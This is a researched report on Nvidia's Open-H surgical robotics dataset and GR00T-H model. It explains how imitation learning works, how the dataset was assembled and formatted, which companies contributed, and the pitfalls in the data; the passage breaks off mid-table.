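# Open-H and Nvidia's Surgical Robotics Initiative: What the Dataset Contains and What It Trains

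## How surgical robots work today and how a robot can learn from recordings

Open-H (short for Open-H-Embodiment) is a public collection of about 780 hours of recordings from medical robots, mostly video paired with a record of how the robot moved. More than 50 institutions contributed to it. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Open-H-Embodiment* that it is meant to supply enough material to train models that could one day carry out parts of an operation without a person steering. Surgical robots in hospitals today depend almost entirely on a person steering them.

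### A surgeon at a console

In a robotic gallbladder removal, an endoscope (a thin camera) and several long instruments with jaws or blades at the tip enter the abdomen through a few small cuts. Mechanical arms on a cart beside the patient hold all of them. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from the endoscope, and moves a pair of hand controls. A computer turns each hand movement into a movement of an instrument, whose tip bends like a wrist, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop.

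The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, describes this layout on its page *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* and says that such a device is "not actually a robot", since a person has to control it throughout the operation. People still call these machines robots, and they are common. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot, counted more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025 (*20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally*, 2026).

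In this arrangement, which engineers call teleoperation, a person steers the robot's every movement from a console. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source software library for robot learning, describes the person as making the decisions and the machine as supplying the mechanics. Every command passes through a computer as numbers, so the computer can store it. The stored positions, orientations and movements of the arms and instruments are the robot's kinematics. An episode is one continuous recording, such as a single attempt to pick up a needle. An embodiment is a particular robot body with its own arms, instruments and cameras. The da Vinci and the Versius, a robot from the British company CMR Surgical, are different embodiments, and the same numbers can produce quite different motions on the two.

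Surgeons perform millions of operations a year, but publicly available surgical video shows only the endoscope's view. *SurgVIL* (2026), a project that tries to train surgical robots from such video, starts from the problem that the footage has no matching kinematics, the record of how the robot moved. For its own laboratory recordings, the team had a person teleoperate a da Vinci research robot while the system logged camera images and kinematics together, and it treated the logged movements as accurate labels. A public video of the same task shows a needle rising from a surface but does not include the command that raised it.

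### Learning by imitation

A policy is a model that computes a robot's next movements from what its cameras and other sensors currently register. The simplest way to train one from recordings is behavior cloning, a form of imitation learning. For example, a dataset might contain 250 recordings of an expert picking up a needle. Each moment in a recording pairs a picture (needle on the left, jaws open, a small gap between them) with the movement the expert made next (down and slightly left). Training adjusts the policy until the movements it computes from the pictures are close to the expert's across all the recordings.

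*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook treatment, casts this as ordinary supervised learning. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the expert's action, and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average mismatch over the dataset $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o_t, a_t) \in D} \; L\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

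where the loss $L$ measures how far the policy's answer lies from the expert's. Nobody has to write down what a good stitch is. The robot also doesn't have to find out by trial and error, which is how the main alternative, reinforcement learning, proceeds, and which has obvious drawbacks near living tissue.

In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this on a da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a da Vinci converted for laboratory use. One person teleoperated the robot through 224 lifts of a rubber pad standing in for tissue, 250 needle pickups with a handover from one arm to the other, and 500 knots. The policy received four images at a time, two from the endoscope and two from small cameras on the instruments' wrists. It output a short sequence of upcoming movements for both arms, including how far to open the jaws.

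The best version lifted the pad in all 10 trials, picked up and handed over the needle in all 9, and tied the knot in 18 of 20. It predicted how far the instrument should move from its current position. An otherwise similar version, which predicted the instrument's absolute position in space, tied no knots. The dVRK's joint sensors are so inaccurate that the computed position of an instrument can be wrong by as much as 5 centimetres, and an absolute position that was correct on recording day may be wrong after somebody shifts the arms. When the team moved the arms and replayed a recorded path, the absolute version strayed by up to 2.8 millimetres and the relative versions by no more than 0.9. These were small trials by one laboratory on artificial materials, apart from one needle test against a background of pork. They do show that a few hundred demonstrations can be enough for a robot to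 learn a short surgical task, and that kinematic data need careful handling before they are used for training.

Imitation has two weaknesses that matter later in this report. One is that the policy learns what to do only in situations that the expert got into, and experts get into few bad ones. A small early error can leave the needle at an angle that hardly occurs in the recordings. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that the policy's next prediction is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes the robot even further from the situations in the recordings. Researchers call this covariate shift. A common partial remedy is to execute only the first part of each predicted sequence, take new images and predict again, so that the policy can respond to its own deviations. However, this cannot teach the policy a correction that no demonstration contains. Another remedy is to record recoveries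 on purpose. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset of gallbladder surgery on pig organs outside the body, includes both recovery maneuvers and clean executions.

The other weakness is that several different movements can be correct for the same image. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that averages them steers into the obstacle. Current policies therefore usually learn a distribution over possible movement sequences and generate one coherent sequence from it.

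Cadene and colleagues note that Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), the compact single-task method behind the best SRT results, can produce good policies from as few as 50 demonstrations, but that users have to retrain it whenever the experimental conditions change. This is a practical limit in hospitals, where conditions change all the time.

### The argument for pooling recordings

Large and varied training sets made language models, and then general-purpose robots, more capable, and a single model can learn from several robot bodies at once. Surgery had no large shared pool of recordings. Open-H is based on the argument that building one should produce better surgical policies than each laboratory can train alone.

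The claim about size has good support outside medicine. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They used growing amounts of teleoperated data from nine types of two-armed robot, and success rose steadily between 3,000 and 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. The finished model still succeeded only about 17% of the time across 100 real tasks on four robots, although that beat its competitors. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from a project that has passed 100,000 hours of data, likewise reports that prediction errors on unseen recordings fall as the data grows. This is weaker evidence, because Nelson and colleagues warn that such errors are a poor guide to whether a robot completes its task.

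Open-H is small by these standards. The lowest point on Wu and colleagues' curve is 3,000 hours, nearly four times the whole of Open-H, so the curve supports the expectation that more data improves performance but doesn't show how much 780 hours would improve it.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration of 21 institutions, is the landmark work behind the claim that one model can learn from several robot bodies. The team converted 60 existing datasets into one format, producing a collection of more than a million recorded robot movements from 22 embodiments. To let one network drive different arms, they reduced every robot's commands to the same seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. They scaled the numbers separately for each dataset and converted them back for whichever robot was in use. The alignment was coarse,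 so the same numbers could still produce very different motions on two robots.

They then retrained two existing Google models on data from nine of the robot arms. The most informative experiment compared the larger model, RT-2, with RT-2-X, the version trained on the pooled data. The team had a Google robot attempt skills that appeared in recordings of another robot, the WidowX, but not in its own. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. When the team retrained RT-2-X without the WidowX recordings, its success rate fell to 42.8%, which is decent evidence that the skills came from the other robot's data. Nelson and colleagues cite the gain from RT-2 to RT-2-X as approximately 50%, which is correct in percentage points (48.5), but the success rate nearly tripled.

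The other results were more mixed. The smaller model, RT-1-X, succeeded 50% more often on average than earlier methods on robots with little data of their own. On robots that already had plenty, training on pooled data made the small model worse. It scored 73% on the Google robot's familiar skills, against 92% for the version trained on that robot alone. RT-2-X, which has far more parameters, scored 91% on the same skills, but it did no better than RT-2 on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots absent from the training data and gave no rule for predicting when transfer would occur.

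Later work has gone further but still doesn't supply that rule. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, got a robot to fold a T-shirt although its own training data contained no laundry folding. It matched expert human operators who were teleoperating that robot on the task for the first time. A model trained naively on demonstrations of different quality and style averages them into something mediocre, so the team labelled its data with details such as speed, quality and mistakes. However, *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) notes that policies trained with data from many robots often do not significantly beat policies trained on the target robot alone. According to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026), nobody yet knows what carries over when other robots' data is added. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, links success to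 compatible observations and actions and to how well the pooled data represents the target robot.

The least disputed part of the argument is that surgery lacked such a pool. ImitateCholec, one of the larger earlier collections, holds about 20 hours from a single type of robot. The shortage is partly legal and commercial. Researchers who record in an operating room must satisfy safety protocols, ethics review boards and patient privacy rules. Surgical robots are also closed commercial products, and extracting clean kinematics from them takes engineering that a researcher with an ordinary laboratory arm never has to do. Kim and colleagues point out that da Vinci systems often record video and kinematics for review after surgery, and they saw those archives as a large stock of potential training data, though archives held by hospitals or companies are still far from being a public dataset.

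### Why surgery may be different

Early attempts to adapt models trained on kitchen and warehouse tasks to surgery, without first training them on pooled surgical data, went badly. On SutureBot, a benchmark in which a dVRK must complete a stitch in a silicone pad, several leading general-purpose VLAs did significantly worse than an ACT policy trained from scratch on about six hours of the benchmark's own recordings. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difference between household tasks and surgery, not to the models' design. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the ACT policy also differed from the VLAs in design.

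Surgery differs from laboratory tasks such as picking up a cup in several ways. Tissue stretches when an instrument pulls on it, and its response depends on how fast and how long the instrument pulls, whereas a cup keeps its shape in the gripper. An endoscope moves inside the body under uneven light, and instruments often block its view, while a laboratory camera usually sits on a fixed mount. A robot that drops a cup can often try again, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. This makes covariate shift much more serious in surgery, because many steps must succeed in order and some errors are impossible to recover from.

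These differences are a reason to collect surgical data specifically. Pooling that data may not help, though, because surgical robots also differ from one another. Many move their instruments with cables that stretch and wear, so even two machines of the same model can respond differently to the same command. Even if recordings from a WidowX can help a Google robot, only experiments on surgical robots can show whether recordings from one surgical robot help another.

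Developers use pooled surgical data to supplement general robot data. They start with a model that has already learned from a broad mixture of images, text and robot movements. They then post-train it, which means continuing its training on a large body of data from one field, here surgery. Finally, they fine-tune it with a smaller round of training on one robot and one task, such as suturing on the dVRK in a particular laboratory. GR00T-H, the robot-control model that Nvidia and its partners built with Open-H, follows this order. If the argument for pooling is right, surgical post-training should let a laboratory reach a given success rate with fewer recordings of its own, or a higher rate with the same number. To test this directly, researchers can fine-tune two versions of the general model on identical recordings, one with surgical post-training and one without, and compare them on the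 same robot.

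## What Nvidia announced and what each company does in it

The AI chipmaker Nvidia presented Open-H and GR00T-H on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its conference in San Jose. Most of that day's robotics news concerned factories, warehouses and humanoid robots. GamesBeat's *Nvidia releases open physical AI models for healthcare robotics* lists four medical items ("physical AI" is Nvidia's name for AI that controls machines):

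- Open-H is the dataset, meant for training and testing medical robots.
- GR00T-H is the VLA model trained on it, meant for controlling surgical robots.
- Cosmos-H is a family of models that generate surgical video. Developers can use it to produce extra training footage or to try out a policy without a robot.
- Rheo is a blueprint, or ready-made starting point, for simulating a hospital, including how people move, how they use medical devices and how supplies travel.

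All four accompany Isaac for Healthcare, Nvidia's existing platform for developing medical robots. In Nvidia's example workflow, a developer loads a robot, its instruments and a model of a patient into a simulator, generates synthetic recordings, trains a policy on them and moves the policy to a real dVRK. Before Open-H, developers who also wanted real surgical recordings could collect their own or use small public datasets such as ImitateCholec. Open-H gives them a much larger set, and GR00T-H is a policy already trained on it. Rheo is less closely related to the others because it simulates the hospital around the robot.

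The GamesBeat article is a good record of Nvidia's claims, but not an independent check on them. Proximie, one of the companies involved, posted the same opening text on its own site and credited it to Nvidia (2026).

### Who gave data and who uses the tools

Nvidia calls most of the companies adopters or partners, but those words cover very different commitments. A company may have contributed recordings to Open-H, or it may only be using Nvidia's software or testing Nvidia's hardware.

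| Company | Recordings in Open-H | Nvidia software | Nvidia hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMR Surgical | about 500 hours | Cosmos-H | evaluating IGX Thor since 2025 |
| Rob Surgical | about 9 hours | adopter, use not specified | none announced |
| Moon Surgical | about 7 minutes | adopter, use not specified | none announced |
| Virtual Incision | yes | none announced | none announced |
| Johnson & Johnson MedTech | none listed | Isaac for Healthcare, a Cosmos-based model | adopting IGX Thor |
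| Medtronic | none listed | one division exploring a simulator | exploring IGX Thor; Nvidia computing in a new product |
| PeritasAI | none listed | Isaac for Healthcare, Rheo | none announced |
| Proximie | none listed | Cosmos-H | none announced |

CMR Surgical contributed far more than anyone else, providing 64% of Open-H and about four fifths of the hours recorded on surgical robots. The company says it gave close to 500 hours of anonymised data from its Versius robot, in a statement included in Surgical Robotics Technology's *CMR Surgical Advances Physical AI with NVIDIA*. The inventory that Nelson and colleagues published in April has a matching total, with about 489 hours from operations on patients and 11 from exercises on benchtop models.

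CMR also uses Cosmos-H to generate synthetic surgical data and to evaluate new policies for future versions of Versius. Nvidia (2026) describes this as training and validating robotic intelligence "prior to clinical deployment", but neither company gives a deployment date. In July 2026 CMR demonstrated one use at the Society of Robotic Surgery's annual meeting. *輝達聯手 CMR Surgical 展演 AI 手術機器人預測能力* (康, 2026) reports that the company combined its newer robot, Versius Plus, with Cosmos-H-Dreams, a real-time model that predicts how the surgical site may change in response to a proposed robot movement. Predicting these changes is still far from operating autonomously.

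Johnson & Johnson MedTech works on Monarch, a robot that reaches the kidney through the body's natural passages, and uses Nvidia's anatomical simulation and a Cosmos-based model to generate and enhance training data. By July, Nvidia was describing the project as building digital twins (detailed virtual copies) of Monarch, with simulated anatomy and kidney stones. Johnson & Johnson is not listed as a data contributor, and Nvidia calls the model "Cosmos-based" without naming Cosmos-H, so the project may not use Open-H.

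The smaller companies split in a similar way. Rob Surgical, from Barcelona, contributed recordings of six operations with its BiTrack robot. Moon Surgical, from Paris, contributed a few minutes of camera guidance with its Maestro. Virtual Incision, from Nebraska, contributed recordings of its MIRA robot, although Nvidia did not name the company in the March announcement. PeritasAI uses Isaac for Healthcare and Rheo to train humanoid robots in simulation to help surgical teams manage instruments, implants and workflow in the operating room. Proximie uses Cosmos-H to train models that interpret operating-room images and surgical video for the staff. Neither PeritasAI's nor Proximie's project has a robot operate on a patient.

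Intuitive, the market leader, is not in the announcement or the list of contributors, although its robots appear throughout Open-H. Much of the da Vinci material comes from university laboratories that recorded on the dVRK. Nelson and colleagues disclose that two of them have received research grants from Intuitive, but none of them works there.

### What Medtronic does

In its main robotics release, Nvidia wrote that Medtronic, one of the largest medical device companies, "is exploring" IGX Thor for surgical robots. GamesBeat's *Nvidia IGX Thor brings real-time physical AI to the industrial edge* uses "is evaluating". The summary at the top of Nvidia's release lists Medtronic with CMR among companies "building on NVIDIA technology to develop and deploy physical AI at scale", which could be misread as meaning that Medtronic helped to build Open-H.

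IGX Thor is a computer for machines that must process sensor data where they operate, such as trains, factory robots and surgical systems. A robot maker could use it to run a model in the operating room without sending video to a distant data centre. A company can test IGX Thor without having any surgical recordings. Medtronic's interest in Nvidia hardware predates the announcement. In August 2025, Nvidia (2025) named Medtronic among the early adopters of Jetson Thor, a related robotics computer.

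There is no public sign that Medtronic gave data. It is not among the 50 affiliations in the Open-H paper or the 33 contributing organisations that Nelson and colleagues credit on the dataset's page. The paper names nine surgical systems, and Medtronic's surgical robot, Hugo, is not one of them. On the opening day of GTC, Medtronic (2026) announced two talks by its executives, on digital twins and on industrial autonomy, and did not mention Open-H.

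Later news suggests that Medtronic is a customer for Nvidia's computing. In July 2026, Medtronic presented Touch Surgery Aide, a computer platform for the operating room that uses Nvidia's chips and software. The trade publication MedTech Dive also covered the launch. Medtronic's *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026) describes its first application for robotic surgery, an FDA-cleared program that notifies the surgeon when certain instruments leave the camera's view. The application does not move the robot. Medtronic does not connect it with Open-H or GR00T-H, or specify IGX Thor as the platform's computer. Separately, Nvidia wrote in July that Medtronic's Structural Heart division "is exploring" simulation with artificial X-ray images for research on steering catheters.

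### How the dataset came together

Open-H began with a steering committee. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Leads Collaboration Building Foundation for Physical AI in Healthcare* names Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, Nassir Navab of the Technical University of Munich and Mahdi Azizian of Nvidia as members. The dataset's page still lists the "community & Steering Group" as its steward, while Nvidia hosts and maintains the files.

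The group gathered recordings from many laboratories and companies. Many contributors had built their own equipment and software to get data out of clinical robots, so their file formats differed. To make the collection usable, the project published a guide for contributors, conversion scripts and validation tools. Each contributor had to supply its recordings in a common format and describe the robot, the recording method and the operator's skill.

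Huver, Nelson and colleagues, in *The First Healthcare Robotics Dataset and Foundational Physical AI Models*, counted 35 organisations and 778 hours of recordings at the launch. The April paper reports more than 50 institutions and 780 hours. Since the hours hardly changed, the higher number of institutions probably comes more from a different way of counting than from new recordings. For instance, the paper counts the hospitals and companies its authors belong to, including the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which is not on the contributor list. Huver and colleagues have invited further contributions, particularly recordings that capture what the operator intended and how the attempt turned out.

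Johns Hopkins did much of the scientific work. Three of the paper's six joint first authors work there, with two from Nvidia and one from Munich, and its laboratories supplied more than 50 hours of recordings, mostly from dVRK robots. Krieger's group had already trained policies on such recordings, including in the SRT experiments described earlier. Munich's role is clearer in the planning than in the testing. Navab helped to supervise the project and raise funds, and Dianye Huang, Munich's joint first author, helped to conceive it and curate the data. Public agencies in the US, Europe and Asia funded many of the academic contributors, so Nvidia did not pay for the whole effort.

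Nvidia nevertheless took part in nearly every stage. Its employees helped to conceive and supervise the project, trained the models and helped to evaluate them. Two CMR employees also worked on the evaluation. Nelson and colleagues declare three competing interests, including that Krieger co-founded Semaphor Surgical, which contributed recordings. They state that the other authors have none, though these include employees of Nvidia and CMR. The first page lists their affiliations, but the companies with the most to gain also helped to produce the test results.

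### What Nvidia and CMR gain

Nvidia gives Open-H away and sells the computers that developers use to train, simulate and run robot models. At GTC, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's offer as a "full-stack platform" of computing, open models and software. The free parts create demand for the hardware. Training the Cosmos-H simulator took about 10,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. A company that wants its own version needs similar chips for fine-tuning. To run a model beside the patient, it also needs a computer such as IGX Thor, which Nvidia sells as modules and boards.

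Nvidia gives more public-spirited reasons for openness. When it released Medical Physics Simulation, an open-source addition to Isaac for Healthcare, in July, it argued that open models let developers reproduce results, find limitations and build evidence for regulators. These benefits are real and compatible with the commercial motive. Anyone can inspect and adapt the July software, but it runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own chips. The strategy can also benefit Nvidia when companies donate no data, as with Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic, which are both adopting or testing its products.

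CMR benefits less directly. It gets models already trained on data from its own robot, along with a simulator that can generate more Versius footage. It had been working towards something like this before Open-H became public. In October 2025, when CMR announced that it was evaluating IGX Thor, its chief technology officer, Chris Fryer, described a "strategic intent" to use AI in a statement that CMR's investor CIC (2025) reposted. In March he added that Versius was well placed to share data because it was the most software-driven robot on the market, though this is partly a sales claim.

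Competition probably also influenced CMR's decision to share data, although CMR doesn't give it as a reason. Surgeons had used Versius in about 40,000 operations by October 2025, while they use Intuitive's da Vinci robots in millions a year. CMR can't match that experience alone, so it has more to gain than Intuitive from pooling data and less to lose by sharing its records. It also seems to have shared records of only a small part of its robots' operating time. Even if the average Versius operation took just one hour, the 489 hours of surgery in Open-H would be little more than 1% of the total.

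CMR and the Open-H researchers describe the goal differently. Fryer said in October that the aim of AI "isn't to replace surgeons, but to empower them", and CMR's March statement stresses assistance, training and wider access to surgery. Nelson and colleagues write openly about autonomous surgical robots. The same recordings can serve both aims, and under the terms of an open dataset, CMR cannot limit their use to the aim it prefers.

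## What a single recording holds

CMR and the university laboratories both contributed recordings to Open-H as episodes, each containing video, kinematics and a short text naming the task. Nvidia's *GR00T-H* model card describes the video and kinematics as time-synchronised, so each video frame has a matching row of numbers for the robot's arms at nearly the same moment.

Episodes vary widely in length. Nelson and colleagues list hours and episode counts for the contributed datasets, which work out to an average of about 12 seconds per episode for SutureBot, the stitching benchmark, and about 96 minutes for Rob Surgical's bowel operations. The Versius hernia, hysterectomy and prostate episodes all average 59 seconds, so CMR evidently cut its operations into pieces of about a minute. The total of 125,815 episodes is therefore a poor measure of how much Open-H contains.

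### One stitching episode, file by file

The SutureBot part of Open-H has 1,452 episodes. In each, a person teleoperates a dVRK-Si, a later version of the dVRK, through part of a stitch in a silicone pad, such as picking up the needle. The files sit in a folder structure like this:

```
README.md
meta/     info.json, episodes.jsonl, tasks.jsonl
data/     episode_000000.parquet
videos/   endoscope.left/episode_000000.mp4
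          endoscope.right/episode_000000.mp4
          wrist.left/episode_000000.mp4
          wrist.right/episode_000000.mp4
```

The MP4 files are videos, two from the left and right lenses of a stereo endoscope and two from small cameras on the wrists of the instruments. At 30 frames a second, an average episode has about 356 frames per camera.

The Parquet file is a table with one row per picture. Isaac for Healthcare's *Surgical Robotic Generative Physics Simulator*, a tutorial that converts the public SutureBot recordings into such a table, puts 20 numbers in each row, ten for each arm:

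$$(\underbrace{x,\ y,\ z}_{\text{position}},\ \underbrace{r_1, \dots, r_6}_{\text{orientation}},\ \underbrace{j}_{\text{jaw angle}})$$

The position is in metres and the jaw angle in radians. The six orientation numbers are the first two rows of a 3×3 rotation matrix, and the third row can be calculated from them. All 20 numbers are setpoints, the positions the system commanded the arms to reach. In behavior cloning, these numbers serve as the expert's action $a_t$ and the pictures as the observation $o_t$.

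The small text files in the "meta" folder connect the table to the videos. They contain the frame rate, the column names, the list of episodes and the wording of each task. A program uses the frame rate to match rows to pictures. At 30 frames per second, row 120, counting from zero, matches the picture 4 seconds into each video. Seeed Studio's guide to running a related Nvidia model uses the same layout for a robot with a front and a side camera, so software that can load one of these datasets can usually load the other.

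The README is written for people, and Nelson and colleagues' template for it covers the robot, recording method and operators' skill, as well as how the contributing team synchronised the sensors, what it varied between episodes and how the numbers represent movement. A good example is the README for the *SutureBot2 Wound Closure Dataset* (Haworth, 2026), a separate 20-hour release from Johns Hopkins in the same format, with stitches in pork belly. It gives details that a user couldn't easily work out from the tables. The team rearranged the tissue, robot and wrist cameras before every episode. Operators kept recording after a mistake and recovered from it, which makes the data useful against covariate shift. Only 7 of the 20 hours have frame-by-frame labels of the operator's actions.

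### Why the project chose one format

The recordings use version 2.1 of the LeRobot format, from the software library of the same name. Because the format is shared, anyone can train on all 119 contributed datasets without writing a converter for each team's files.

Nelson and colleagues chose LeRobot because many robotics researchers already use it and because it saves space, by their figures up to 98% compared with two other common formats, RLDS and HDF5. Part of the saving comes from lossy video compression, which discards some fine detail. In *SurgSync*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a recording system for the dVRK and released about 6.6 hours of data with uncompromised full-HD video, which takes up 670 gigabytes, or about 100 per hour. Open-H takes up 4.5 terabytes for 750 hours, or about 6 gigabytes per hour, according to Nelson and colleagues' dataset page. Resolution and the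 number of cameras account for some of the difference.

Standard LeRobot has no fields for some medical information, such as ultrasound machine settings or the current phase of an operation, so the project wrote guidelines for adding them. Version 2.1 is no longer the newest, and Palma, Bartnik and van Strien (2026), in *Releasing physical AI data & models with LeRobot and Hugging Face*, advise teams that publish robot data to use version 3.

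A common format lets a program find the numbers in each recording, but those numbers may still mean different things. According to Nvidia's *GR00T-H* (2026) code guide, institutions differ in their coordinate conventions, frame rates, cameras and ways of recording movement. Nvidia therefore wrote separate settings for each of 16 robot configurations to convert the movements into a shared form for training.

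### Why video alone is not enough

A developer can't always work out the missing command from the motion in a video. When an instrument presses on tissue, the operator may be commanding a position a few millimetres deeper than the tip can reach, but the video shows the instrument at rest. Tightening the jaws on a needle they already hold also changes almost nothing in the picture. A policy trained to reproduce only the visible motion could stop pushing or gripping while the task still requires force.

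Even recordings with kinematics don't always include every command. The *SurgSync* dataset card describes 205 episodes from the dVRK, some of which are in Open-H. All 205 contain the measured positions of the instruments and the commanded joint angles, but 96 lack the commanded position of the instrument tip. A developer who wants to train on tip positions from those 96 has to calculate the command from the joint angles or use the position the tip reached.

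Because the dVRK's joint sensors are so inaccurate, developers sometimes train a policy on the recorded movements without giving it the robot's measured position as an input. SutureBot2 did this to make its policy rely on the cameras.

### What a user has to know before training

A program that only checks whether the files are complete will miss some mistakes in the data, such as those caused by clutching. A surgeon's hands often reach an awkward position at the console while the instruments are still in the right place. The surgeon then presses a pedal to disconnect the hand controls, moves both hands back to a comfortable position and reconnects, like lifting a computer mouse and putting it down again in the middle of the mat. If a team recorded the movements of the hand controls, the table contains a large movement while the instruments in the video stay still. Training on those rows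 would teach a policy to make a movement that the surgeon never intended the robot to make. Nvidia added a filter for clutching to its training code, but such a filter requires knowing when the surgeon pressed the pedal.

A related problem arises when a robot has more instruments in view than the surgeon is controlling. A surgeon working with two instruments may park a third to hold tissue out of the way. If a user mistakes the parked instrument for an active one, the policy learns that its arm should never move, when it was still only because the surgeon was busy with the other two.

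Coordinates are another source of error. SutureBot2's positions are measured from the robot's base. Its instrument orientations use four numbers, while those in Isaac for Healthcare's version of the original SutureBot use six. Other teams record joint angles or the change since the previous position. A model can train on a mixture of these formats without an error message and learn nonsense. Relating an arm's coordinates to the camera image also requires a calibration between the arm and the camera. The SurgSync team supplies two calibrations for each operating arm, made by two methods, and warns that they are not interchangeable.

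Synchronising the sensors is hard because they run at different speeds. In SurgSync, the endoscope takes 60 pictures a second and a side camera 30, while the robot reports its position about 100 times. The team therefore stored only 10 samples a second, using the nearest reading from each sensor. It allowed a gap of at most 2 milliseconds in episodes it matched during recording, but the side camera could be off by 33 milliseconds in those it matched afterwards.

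The SutureBot2 team paired each left endoscope picture with the most recent earlier picture or reading from every other source. The wrist cameras take 15 pictures a second, so a wrist picture can be almost 67 milliseconds old. In that time, an instrument moving at 5 centimetres a second travels more than 3 millimetres, which matters when the target is the tip of a needle.

The time between rows also varies across Open-H. Dividing the frame counts by the hours in Nelson and colleagues' inventory gives about 10 rows a second for the SurgSync stitches, 30 for SutureBot and 60 for the Versius operations. Three rows ahead is therefore about 0.3 seconds later in the SurgSync data and 0.05 seconds later in the Versius data.

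The operator in a recording may not be a surgeon. Nvidia's model card lists engineers, researchers, medical students and professional surgeons, as well as computer programs that steered the robot. The full SurgSync release has 74 episodes by experts, 94 by intermediate operators and 37 by novices. Two researchers, one with minimal experience, recorded all of SutureBot2, and the README ranks their batches from worst to best. These skill and quality labels can help developers keep a model from averaging good and bad demonstrations.

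The README describes these problems but doesn't correct them. It also covers a dataset as a whole, so a program can't filter out the clumsy episodes unless the contributor stored the operator's skill for each one. Contributors also make labeling mistakes. In 41 of the 205 SurgSync episodes, some of the text describing the current phase or step came from the vocabulary of a different task. The team disclosed these errors, which affect less than 3% of the rows, but other contributors may not have checked as carefully.

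### Extra signals

Many datasets contain data beyond a single video stream and a table of movements. Nelson and colleagues give most of the following counts in their text, but the count for segmentation masks comes from their inventory.

| Signal | Datasets (of 119) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two or more camera views | 72 | 61% |
| Stereo endoscope | 52 | 44% |
| Wrist cameras | 32 | 27% |
| Depth (distance from the camera) | 28 | 24% |
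| Ultrasound | 22 | 18% |
| Segmentation masks | 7 | 6% |
| Eye gaze | 5 | 4% |
| Force | 1 | under 1% |

Software can estimate depth from a stereo endoscope by comparing its two slightly different pictures. Some teams used a depth camera or took exact distances from a simulator. Segmentation masks mark which pixels belong to an instrument or an organ. Five of the seven datasets with masks come from a simulator, which can produce masks automatically. CMR's clinical video also has hand-drawn masks for about half an hour of surgery.

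These shares count each dataset equally, whether it lasts a few minutes or 169 hours, so they make most of Open-H's hours look richer than they are. The Versius recordings make up most of Open-H by duration, and the inventory lists only a single endoscope view for them, with no stereo picture, wrist camera or depth.

The scarcity of force data is probably the most serious gap. Nelson and colleagues single out one dataset for its force data, and it covers ultrasound scanning, in which a robot presses a probe against a surface. How hard an instrument pulls on tissue matters at least as much in surgery, but a developer would have to estimate that force from the video or, where a dataset includes both, from the difference between commanded and measured positions.

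### The datasets without kinematics

In their inventory of Open-H, Nelson and colleagues list 12 of the 119 datasets as released without ground-truth kinematics, meaning the movements that the robot itself recorded. This contradicts their statement that every dataset pairs video with kinematics. Eight of the 12 are benchtop exercises from the University of British Columbia, with 4.42 hours in total, and four are short collections from the University of Tennessee, with 0.23 hours.

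The error has little effect on training. The 12 datasets make up 10% of the collection by number but only 0.6% by duration, and Nvidia left them out of the training mixture for GR00T-H.

All five datasets with eye gaze come from British Columbia, so no recording in Open-H combines where an operator looked with the robot's own record of how it moved. The 12 datasets without that record also include everything recorded on the da Vinci Si and da Vinci Xi, the two commercial da Vinci models in the collection. Nelson and colleagues count both among Open-H's 20 robot platforms, but a developer can obtain ground-truth robot movements for at most 18.

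## What the 780 hours consist of

Nelson and colleagues divide the 780 hours and 125,815 episodes of Open-H into 119 datasets, which cover 20 robot platforms and 33 families of tasks. Each dataset is whatever a contributing group supplied as a unit, so the sizes vary enormously. CMR's prostate operations form a single dataset of 169 hours, while a needle-positioning dataset from Johns Hopkins has two episodes and lasts less than a minute.

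### Why the published totals differ

Publicity for the March launch mentioned over 700 hours and about three dozen collaborators. Huver and colleagues counted 778 hours at the launch, and Nvidia's model card for GR00T-H repeats that figure. The dataset card that Nvidia (2026) keeps with the files lists 750 hours and 120,000 episodes. Nelson and colleagues give 780 hours in their text but 770 in a figure caption.

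The datasets in the paper's inventory add up to about 780 hours, so 780 is the better figure to use. Both numbers on the dataset card are 4 to 5% lower, probably because they were rounded down or taken from an earlier count. The card dates the collection to February 2026, and in late May it still gave the same totals and mentioned no additions. The different figures therefore almost certainly describe one collection at nearly the same size, rather than growth from 700 hours to 780.

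The number of contributors is less clear. The paper's counts of institutions range from 49 to more than 50, and the dataset card names 33 organisations. However, Nelson and colleagues credit the 119 datasets to only 25 groups, a few of them joint ones such as the University of Science and Technology of China with the robot maker Tuodao. Leeds, Vanderbilt and Northwell appear on the card but have no dataset under their own names. They may have helped with another group's recordings, or with planning and software. This makes 25 a better estimate than 50 of how many independent sources of data a model can learn from.

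### Hours by setting, robot and task

Nelson and colleagues sort the datasets into five settings. Clinical recordings come from operations on patients, and benchtop recordings come from artificial models. Ex vivo means tissue outside a body, and in vivo means a living animal or body. The last column below excludes CMR's six datasets.

| Setting | Hours | Share of hours | Datasets | Share of datasets | Hours without CMR |
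| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | 499 | 64% | 11 | 9% | 10 |
| Benchtop | 119 | 15% | 57 | 48% | 108 |
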